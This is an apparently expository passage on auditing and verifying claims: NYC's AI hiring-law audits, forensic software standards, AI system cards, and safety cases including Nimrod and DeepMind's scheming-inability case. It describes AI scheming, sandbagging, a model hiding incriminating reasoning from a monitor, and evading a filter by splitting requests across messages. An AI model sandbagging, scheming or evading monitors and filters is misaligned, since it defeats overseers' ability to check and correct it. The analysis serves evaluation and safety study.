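The researchers could not conclude that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the software's score 60% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 40% needs an audit, but would not need one if the weights were reversed. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use of a tool, and applicants have no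 way to check.

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders see no evidence that an employer has complied but lack the information to show that it has not. The employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have done an audit and kept the results private on legal advice.

Deciding that the law does not apply can make financial sense for an employer. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published audit showing a large disparity could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. They suggest that employers' discretion may also explain why nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, since companies with worse results had good reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

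### The Comptroller's second look

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had examined the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

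Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI, carries out bias audits under the law, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. DCWP had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and could ask the city's technology office for help, but in this review its staff didn't use the workbook or ask for help.

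The Comptroller's review was in effect a back-check, a second, independent review of cases that the first reviewer had already approved. The 17 findings are only potential violations, and several may concern the same company, but even if half of them are mistaken, DCWP missed most of what there was to find. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review provides no evidence about employers that published none.

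DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

Vague or weak wording explains only part of this. The law required an independent auditor, for instance, so DCWP had grounds to object when an auditor's independence was in doubt. But even a more diligent reviewer would have had trouble rejecting an audit for not knowing the race of half the applicants, since the law required the auditor only to list how many were unknown.

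DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, more use of the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. DCWP cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but most test calls had been misrouted, so it was poorly placed to see such evidence.

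By August 2026 it was still unclear how much DCWP had done. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) warned employers that enforcement could tighten quickly "if DCWP implements the audit's recommendations". The department has gained capacity. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November note to clients, describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. It also describes the commissioner, Sam Levine, as having a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The note names algorithmic decision-making as one of his early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

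More staff and technical skill should help DCWP catch the kinds of problems the Comptroller found. They help less with null compliance, because an employer can still reasonably claim that its tool is outside the law until someone examines how it makes decisions.

### How exact a rule should be

Replacing vague wording with exact rules creates other problems. Exact rules go out of date and don't suit every laboratory. If ASB 018 required every laboratory to test mixtures of up to five people, it would be too lax once the software was handling six, and it would impose unnecessary tests on a laboratory that only analyses two. Exact rules also encourage people to do only what the words require, and they leave auditors less room for judgement in unusual cases.

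New York's experience supports this objection. The impact ratio is a formula, and some auditors applied it to random numbers. The law also defines a covered tool fairly specifically, which helps an employer's lawyers see how to stay outside the definition. The formula didn't produce uniform results either. Under the law's definition, no impact ratio can exceed 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found that 54% of audits included at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

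Jin and colleagues accept that auditors need some freedom. They propose specifying exactly who must act, the minimum they must do and the intermediate steps they must take, while leaving room for choice elsewhere. For example, a standard can require each laboratory to state an acceptable error rate that its results could fail to meet, without setting the same rate for every laboratory.

Several of the five reports suggest that STRmix's developers did part or all of the testing. Colorado's report begins with a memo recording that the developer had submitted the summary and data files. ASB 018 requires the laboratory to validate the software but doesn't specify which parts of the work it must do itself. If the developer's staff estimated the number of contributors, the results may reveal little about how well the laboratory's own analysts would estimate it.

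The standard requires test samples that represent the range a laboratory intends to analyse, but does not require the laboratory to write that range down. None of the five laboratories stated its range explicitly, so nobody could judge whether the samples were representative. Jin and colleagues had to accept general statements instead, such as a conclusion that the software was fit for its purpose.

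A requirement on their lines might read as follows:

> Before testing, the laboratory shall record the types of mixture it intends to analyse and the highest error rates it will accept for each. Its own analysts shall estimate the number of contributors to every test mixture. The laboratory shall report the error rates obtained with those estimates, and shall not use the software on any type of mixture for which the error rates exceed its recorded limits.

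This wording contains no number that could go out of date, and a reviewer can check each step. A laboratory could still choose a very lenient limit, such as a false negative rate of 20%, but it would have to put that figure in writing, where a defence lawyer could challenge it. It could also test too few mixtures to measure the rates properly, so the standard would need some rule about sample size, or at least require the laboratory to justify the number it chose. Small laboratories would probably object to the extra work. Jin and colleagues expect the users of a standard to press for flexibility, and recommend including other people, such as defence lawyers, in the drafting to counterbalance them. They did not test whether a standard rewritten this way leads to better audits.

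The same approach would help with hiring tools. A law could require every employer that uses software to screen applicants to name the software and, if it claims the law does not apply, to state how much weight the software's output carries. An employer that published neither an audit nor a statement would then clearly be breaking the law. The law could also require auditors to use the tool's real output rather than random scores. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that employers send their audits to the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place and keep the old ones. Under the present law, some employers and auditors have replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, leaving no public copy of the old one.

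## Model cards and system cards whose claims cannot be verified

New York's hiring law at least specifies which number an auditor must calculate. AI developers mostly decide what goes into a model card or system card, although some now have legal duties to publish safety information. A card is more useful to outside readers when they can test more of its claims.

### Two attempts to count

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* (2026) rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same tests on many models. On a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy, 38.1% of the claims were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Safety claims had the weakest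 support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall share of well-supported claims. Treating all 412 claims as independent would give almost exactly the same range. They probably aren't independent, since someone who leaves one claim in a card unsupported is likely to leave others unsupported too, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. The figures also may not hold for the biggest AI companies, because hobbyists and universities post cards on Hugging Face too.

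In *From Claim to Check* (2026), Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers of leading models, and tested whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information released with it. On a six-field rubric, 21% were directly verifiable. The others failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test was incomplete, or the reader had no access to something the test depended on. Chaudhury calls the study a proof of concept. With only 61 claims, sampling error alone leaves a plausible range of about 13% to 33% for the true share.

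The two results measure different things. A developer might support its claim well by describing a careful internal test in detail, but withhold the questions a reader would need to repeat the test.

### What an unverifiable claim is worth

Suppose the developer of the invented filter publishes its 99% figure but not the test requests or the log. Outsiders can't check the figure, but it may still be accurate. The developer may have kept the requests private because they would help someone make a weapon. Even a verifiable claim may be false, since a reader who repeats the test may find that the figure is wrong. Chaudhury's 21% therefore does not measure how many of the claims are false.

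A reader who can't check a claim has to rely on the developer's honesty and competence. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) note in *Don't Trust the Process* that competing companies may be tempted to misrepresent how well their systems perform, and that outsiders' limited access makes this easier. If nobody can repeat the test, a developer whose filter stops 80% of requests takes less risk in reporting 99%. An unverifiable claim should therefore raise a reader's confidence less than one that rivals and critics have had months to test and have not refuted.

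Ambiguous wording is the easiest of Chaudhury's problems to fix. A developer can replace "our filter is highly robust" with a block rate and a definition of "block" without revealing anything dangerous.

### Strong results, reassuring conclusions

Sometimes a developer publishes a clear claim and real test results but leaves out the argument that connects them. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, made this complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. The companies tested their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and often reported that the models performed well. They still concluded that the models were not too dangerous, and mostly did not explain how the results were consistent with that conclusion or what results would have changed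 it.

One example was OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which meant they had not yet crossed its threshold for high risk. The evidence included four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On one, o3 scored so well that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation, the point at which strong models' scores are too similar to distinguish them. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts.

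OpenAI may have had a good reason for its conclusion. Answering written questions is easier than growing a virus, so a model could outscore experts on these tests and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. But if a high score does not show danger, the reader needs to know what would. If OpenAI would have drawn the same conclusion whatever o3 scored, the tests had no bearing on that conclusion, and reporting them was a formality.

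*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) says that OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for internal use, so there probably was some limit for o3. But a reader of the o3 report could not tell what the thresholds were or how close the model had come to them.

Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them to human scores. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of them. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it thought might be dangerous, but a less capable model can still be dangerous.

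Stein-Perlman also argued that companies underestimated their models because they were poor at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that its model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, but its test could not support that conclusion.

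Stein-Perlman described the elicitation examples as cherry-picked, so they show that the problem existed but not how common it was. Stein-Perlman also accepted that Google DeepMind's results on cybersecurity were low enough to suggest safety. The main complaint still holds, because a company can state what would change its mind without running any extra tests. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) advises policymakers to ask what a developer claims, what it tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. The reports that Stein-Perlman criticised usually lacked that evidence, which a safety case would have to include.

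### A system card from September 2026

The o3 report is now 20 months old, and OpenAI has since published part of the missing step, at least for cybersecurity. Under its safety framework, a model is "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal. OpenAI set out these conditions before releasing GPT-6 Astra. It later announced that, given test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capabilities. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) then rated the model Critical.

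Here a reader can follow the reasoning from definition to conclusion. OpenAI was also more cautious than it had been with o3, because it treated failure to rule out a danger as a reason for stricter protection. The conditions still describe abilities instead of scores, and two reviewers could disagree about how many systems count as "many". But outsiders can at least argue about a stated threshold, as METR did in its November review of Anthropic's risk report.

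Once a company has rated a model dangerous, the case for releasing it depends on its safeguards and behaviour, and the same gap can appear there. Most of the seven points in the card's opening summary compare Astra with an earlier model. For example, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page), compared with 96.23% for an earlier model. Failures therefore fell about eighteenfold, but whether that is enough depends on how many attacks the model will meet and how much harm each could do. If the rate held in real use, about 2,100 of every million attacks would succeed.

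Another claim in the card is hard to verify even though OpenAI was fairly open about it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can't repeat the simulation because they don't have the tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the flags came from a monitor that reads this reasoning, some of the drop might mean that misbehaviour had become harder to see, a doubt readers can raise only because OpenAI published both findings.

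Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings. It later corrected some health scores after finding an error in its test setup. A dated change log records both revisions.

### A standard for reporting tests

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a list of what developers should disclose about tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The list has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test concerns, how the developer built and graded the test, how the developer drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, a comparison such as human experts' scores, and the interpretation of the results. Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

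A developer earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and one point for meeting its fuller version. For example, the minimum for reporting human experts' scores is a summary figure such as the average. For full credit, the developer must also give the uncertainty, justify its choice of figure and disclose any important differences between the experts' test and the model's. One criterion covers Stein-Perlman's missing step by requiring the developer to state what evidence would have significantly changed its conclusion.

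Reed and colleagues checked the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, against STREAM. At least one report met 16 of STREAM's 23 criteria at least partly, and eight fully. Individual tests met fewer. The best-reported test in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 20 for the best in the o3 report and 11 of 23 for the best in the Claude report. None of the three companies gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusion.

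This agrees with Stein-Perlman's reading, though the two readings are not fully independent, because Stein-Perlman gave feedback on STREAM. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped write STREAM. They had two people assess most of the tests separately, and sent the judgments to the companies for comment. The reports they chose were among the most detailed of their time, so other developers were probably disclosing less.

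A missing detail in OpenAI's reporting hid a real difference between two models. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, SecureBio measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. OpenAI's figure was correct, but a reader would have concluded from it that the newer model was no better at virology. SecureBio could show the improvement because it had the questions and access to the models.

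### A standard for reporting who did the testing

STREAM mostly covers the test itself, and *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similar checklist for the circumstances in which a test is carried out. An evaluator should report who carried out the work, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the results. The evaluator should also explain its choices, assumptions and limitations. If a team found no serious flaws in a model, a reader would want to know whether it had two days or two months, and whether its contract let it publish unfavorable results.

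Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and outside organisations, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators examined and 1.15 for how they examined it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers selection, payment and conflicts of interest. Only three reports gave any details on integrity, and these were mostly about people who took the tests for comparison with the model, not the evaluators. No report stated what changes would make its findings obsolete.

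An evaluation developer at an AI company said that such details are left out partly for lack of time and partly because people believe the technical details are enough to show that an evaluation is good.

### When the standard becomes the checklist

A company could fill in every item of either standard and still have a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can comply even if its tests are "highly flawed", as long as readers have enough information to discover the flaws. They warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. Staufer and colleagues likewise gave full marks to any evaluator that disclosed and justified its lack of outside review.

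McCaslin and colleagues tried to make empty answers harder to write. They replaced vague questions, such as whether the report describes how the developer made the test, with specific ones, such as whether it gives the question-writers' experience. This helps, but the items still differ a good deal in what they give a reader to work with:

| Item | Enough to satisfy it | What an outsider can check |
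|---|---|---|
| Did the developer compare its automated grader with human experts? (STREAM) | "No, for lack of time" | Nothing about the grader's accuracy |
| Did the evaluator have enough time? (Audit Cards) | "Yes" | Very little, since "enough" is a matter of opinion |
| Does the evaluator have financial ties to the developer? (Audit Cards) | "No" | Contracts and accounts, if someone can obtain them |
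| What is a typical question and answer? (STREAM) | One example, with dangerous details removed | An expert can judge how difficult it is |
| How many questions and runs were there, what was the score, and how uncertain is it? (STREAM) | A few figures | Whether the figures are consistent with each other |

Readers can catch some errors in a model card or system card by checking whether its numbers are consistent. If a model answers 60% of 50 questions correctly in one run, the usual 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. A developer that reports a margin of 2 points for this result has made a mistake or is measuring something else, and a reader who does the calculation can ask which.

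The item on falsifying evidence falls in between. A developer could write that it would have changed its mind only if the model had scored 100% on every test, just as a crime laboratory could choose a very lenient error limit. To get full credit, the developer must also disclose whether it registered this interpretation in advance, but "we did not" appears to be an acceptable answer. Critics could still quote the absurd limit, whereas the o3 report gave them no limit to quote. If the developer registered its limits in advance with a named body, such as a government testing institute, anyone can ask that body to confirm the registration.

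A high STREAM score is weak evidence that a model is safe. It is mainly useful to later reviewers, who can rerun a test only if they know which version of the model the developer tested, which tools the model had and which safeguards were on.

### Reasons for withholding detail

Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry, lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to hold back: datasets with safety-critical information, attack methods that could help malicious people, and test questions that might end up in future models' training data. A model trained on the questions may score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Companies also cite trade secrets and privacy, and their elicitation methods may be commercially valuable.

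Under STREAM, a developer can withhold sensitive details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent third party, which then attests to them in the report. The invented developer could keep its dangerous requests private while a government institute confirmed that they were realistic and that the filter had blocked 99% of them. The public would then rely on the institute, so the attestation should describe what the institute did.

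Verification also requires someone able to do it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) warns that existing privacy and consumer agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate misleading disclosures about training data. It recommends that governments not require unverifiable disclosures unless they also create a way to support verification.

Secrecy is harder to justify for the step that Stein-Perlman found missing, the score at which a company would have called its model dangerous. Publishing test questions might help an attacker, but publishing that score would reveal very little. Reed and colleagues offer a better excuse for omitting it, which is that companies weigh many kinds of evidence together and can't reduce the decision to one number in advance. They suggest that a company publish examples of results that would indicate a substantially higher risk, and revise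 them openly if it learns something new.

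## Reviewing a safety case

A developer that writes a safety case has to include the reasoning that leads from its test results to its conclusion, a step missing from many system cards in 2025. Reviewers can then test that reasoning or check only that the developer has laid it out correctly.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. In the notation known as claims, arguments, evidence (CAE), each box, or node, contains one of those three things. The invented developer's safety case for its filter might have four nodes:

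- Claim: the filter blocks at least 99% of the dangerous biology requests that users send.
- Argument: the block rate on a realistic sample of requests is a good guide to the block rate in use.
- Evidence: a log in which the filter blocked 1,984 of 2,000 test requests.
- Evidence: a memo in which two biologists judge the test requests to be realistic.

Lines connect both pieces of evidence to the argument and the argument to the claim. In a bigger case, the top claim rests on smaller claims with their own support. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) discusses a case whose top claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two of the claims supporting it are that the system would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks and that the system poses no risk of novel ones.

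Adelard, which makes software for drawing these diagrams, treats the argument node as optional. To keep diagrams short, a writer can connect a claim directly to its support if the approach is straightforward or readers already understand it. In the filter's case, though, leaving out the node would hide the assumption most likely to be wrong, that the test requests resemble real ones.

### Kelly's four stages of review

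In 2007 Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, described a four-stage process for reviewing such arguments. SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) includes the process in its guidance. GSN, or goal structuring notation, is the main alternative to CAE. In GSN, claims are called "goals" and evidence is called "solutions".

The reviewer first works out the argument: the main claim, the evidence, and how the evidence is supposed to support the claim. The reviewer then checks the notation. Every claim should have something beneath it, and no chain of claims should loop back on itself. The filter's four nodes pass this check easily.

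At the third stage, the reviewer asks whether the writer has given enough detail for anyone to judge the argument. The safety case for the filter doesn't define a "dangerous" request or a "block", or give the filter's version, so the reviewer would return it to the writer.

Finally, the reviewer looks for ways the claim could be false even if all the evidence is accurate. In the filter's case there are at least two. The biologists may know biology well but misjudge how a malicious person would phrase a request. And even if the sample is realistic, 16 failures in 2,000 are compatible with a true block rate as low as about 98.7%, so the log does not firmly establish 99%.

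A review can check only the notation of a safety case and still look thorough. Suppose a reviewer spends six weeks on a 400-node diagram arguing that a filter stops dangerous requests, and returns 60 valid corrections to the notation. The developer makes the changes and the diagram improves, but nobody has asked whether the requests used to test the filter were realistic. The reviewer would have sent the same corrections if the filter stopped only 80% of dangerous requests.

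Kelly himself warned that complicated, colourful diagrams can give both their makers and their viewers too much confidence. The judge Charles Haddon-Cave repeated the warning to nuclear engineers. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalled that, while investigating the loss of a military aircraft, he had seen GSN drawings that were yards long.

### The Nimrod safety case

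On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot air duct. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), commissioned by the British government, examined the wider causes.

The Ministry of Defence had required safety cases for military aircraft since 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

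BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two groups overlap, because both include Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.

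QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team also signed without reading them carefully, then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

QinetiQ's signature carried almost no information, since it would have signed whatever the reports contained. Even a check of form would have helped, because a clerk who counted the entries marked "Open" would have seen that the work was unfinished. That check would have stopped working once the ministry's team had given H73 a label, and someone then had to ask why fuel so close to a very hot duct was tolerable.

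The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, and the people involved widely assumed that it was "safe anyway", so the safety case became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise". Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where crews flew and maintained the aircraft, helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

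He nevertheless recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", to draw attention to managing risk instead of assuming safety. The regulator and the armed services would write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The cases should be succinct, proportionate and easy to understand, with as little documentation as possible. They would have to give "reasonable confirmation" that risks were as low as reasonably practicable, whereas the old definition required a compelling argument that a system was safe.

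In *Nimrod Review*, a statement from December 2009, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

AI developers generally write their own safety cases, so they already follow the advice to do the work in-house, and the advice to involve the people who operate the system is more useful to them. For example, if a safety case relies on staff to notice a model's misbehaviour, the developer should consult the staff who read the alerts when writing it.

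Similar problems have occurred outside the Nimrod case. Haddon-Cave quoted a former railway inspector who had told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for Britain's nuclear inspectors, reproduces Haddon-Cave's list of common shortcomings and adds problems the regulator has seen itself. Some organisations assemble a large safety case from many documents, approve each one separately, and assume that the whole must be sound. Some writers make an unsupported assumption early on, such as that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive the same fire, and later treat it as fact.

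### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined that argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

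The argument has two branches, and its conclusion follows if both are right. The first is that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances. The second, based on DeepMind's tests, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The six reviewers came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce; City St George's, University of London; and the nonprofit SaferAI. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They worked from what DeepMind had published, mainly the safety case, the company's safety framework and the model card. They had no detailed account of who inside Google would use the model or how anyone would supervise it, and no formal hazard analysis.

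Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. Many of the final criticisms were already in these notes. Later, two reviewers took one branch each, examined the logic of every element, then criticised each other's work. They listed the defeaters they found and marked them on DeepMind's diagram.

The team described many of its findings as departures from the rules of CAE. Some of them also affect whether the conclusion is true:

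| Finding | Form or substance |
|---|---|
| The argument uses "or": the model lacks stealth or awareness | Form. The notation discourages this, but the logic can be valid |
| The top claim is incomplete: it refers to "model X" in "deployment Y" | Both. The blanks are easy to fill in, but the risk depends on whether Y means DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| Important terms are undefined, including "severe harm" | Substance. Nobody can test the claim without knowing how much harm counts |
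| Warrants are missing: the case does not explain why some of the support is sufficient | Form if the reviewer only notes the gap, substance if the reviewer asks whether a good explanation exists |
| Defeaters are unresolved: DeepMind listed doubts but did not explain why they were acceptable | Substance. Any of them might overturn the conclusion |

The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves, as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

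The reviewers most strongly challenged DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind had labelled its support for this "threat modelling and examples", but they found little more than a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code.

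Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both events were also accidents, and a deliberate saboteur might need more stealth than someone who makes an honest mistake. But the CrowdStrike failure is enough to cast doubt on DeepMind's premise that severe harm could not happen under ordinary oversight.

The reviewers also asked whether each piece of evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, the same comparison as in the likelihood ratio for reviews. They chose not to publish numbers because they considered them too subjective. They judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim the safety case needed, that the model lacked the abilities in real use. One reason was that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging,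 in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

DeepMind's involvement was limited. It clarified the top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers understood from DeepMind that the claim was deliberately broad because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. But if safety depends on oversight, the safety case needs evidence that the oversight works, and tests of the model's abilities cannot provide it.

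Some of the criticism may be too strict. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and they applied the standard for a deployment decision. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped create the method they used, so their emphasis on its rules is unsurprising. They praised the safety case as unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

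### Searching for defeaters

The method was Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby developed. The writers of a safety case first build the positive argument. They and others then search systematically for defeaters, and record each one and how they dealt with it. They may show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system or the argument to remove it, or accept some remaining risk and explain why.

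The aim is an "indefeasible" argument, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, accepts that certainty would require omniscience and asks only for well-justified belief.

Suppose an outside tester suspects that users could get a dangerous question past the hypothetical filter by splitting it across several innocent-looking messages. The tester has to decide which node to challenge. SCSC warns that reviewers can easily attack valid evidence when the fault lies in how the writer has used it. Here the log is accurate, so the tester should challenge the argument, which depends on the sample covering the kinds of request people send.

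The tester tries 500 split requests and the filter stops 430 of them, or 86%. The developer wants to dismiss the defeater by arguing that people seldom split their requests. If the filter stops 99.2% of ordinary dangerous requests and 86% of split ones, that argument works only if split requests make up no more than about 1.5% of the total, which would keep the overall block rate at about 99%. If they made up 10%, the rate would be 97.9%. The developer can't settle the matter from its records, because they probably omit split requests that got through unnoticed.

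Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for decisions about defeaters in *Defeater Cards*. They drew its 16 criteria from 46 papers and their own experience of building safety cases. Two of the criteria are the rationale for identifying, prioritising or dismissing a defeater and the assumptions behind that rationale. A developer might dismiss a defeater on the grounds that people seldom split up dangerous requests. If the developer also has to write down the assumption that fewer than 1.5% of dangerous requests are split, a reviewer can ask for the evidence.

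The developer has none, so it adds a second filter that reads the whole conversation. The completed card might look like this:

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | Splitting a dangerous question across messages gets it past the filter |
| Who and when | An outside tester with experience of attacking chatbots, during a review of version 3 |
| Where | Conversations with more than one message, because the filter reads each message separately |
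| Why | The filter stopped 430 of 500 split requests. The developer withdrew its argument that such requests are rare because it could not support the 1.5% limit |
| How | A second filter reads whole conversations and stopped 496 of 500 new split requests |
| Remaining risk | The true block rate for split requests could be as low as about 98%. Retest whenever either filter changes |

The developer has answered most of the doubt, but not all. It can test more requests, lower the 99% in its top claim, or explain why it accepts the remaining risk. A later reviewer can see which option the developer chose and repeat the test that led to the choice.

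A careless developer could fill in the same card with "considered, judged unlikely, accepted". Gohar and colleagues want a clear rationale partly to prevent this kind of gaming, but someone still has to read the rationale and disagree with it when it is poor. They tried the cards on two systems and have not yet studied how other people use them.

Small doubts about the parts of a safety case also add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a fragment of the cyber safety case in which seven components all had to hold, and treated the components as independent. A reader would need to be about 99.3% confident in every component to be 95% confident in the fragment's claim. At 95% for each component, confidence in the claim drops to about 70%. They expect 99.3% to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, though a second, separate argument for the same claim could help.

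No one can know that a search has found every defeater. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend including people from outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Language models can also suggest defeaters, but it is hard to tell how many any person or model misses without planting known errors for them to find.

### Confirmation bias

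Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will tend to collect reasons why it is. Haddon-Cave found the same problem in military safety cases, which he called "self-fulfilling" because their writers argued that equipment was safe instead of asking how it might be dangerous. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has noticed that when safety cases rely on expert judgement, the experts usually support the claim.

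Defenders of safety cases accept much of this. Haddon-Cave called them "invaluable" when people use them properly, but admitted that they are open to abuse. He proposed renaming them, among other changes, but a new name may not do much by itself. Anthropic called its February 2026 document a Risk Report, and METR still found the argument in one section inadequate.

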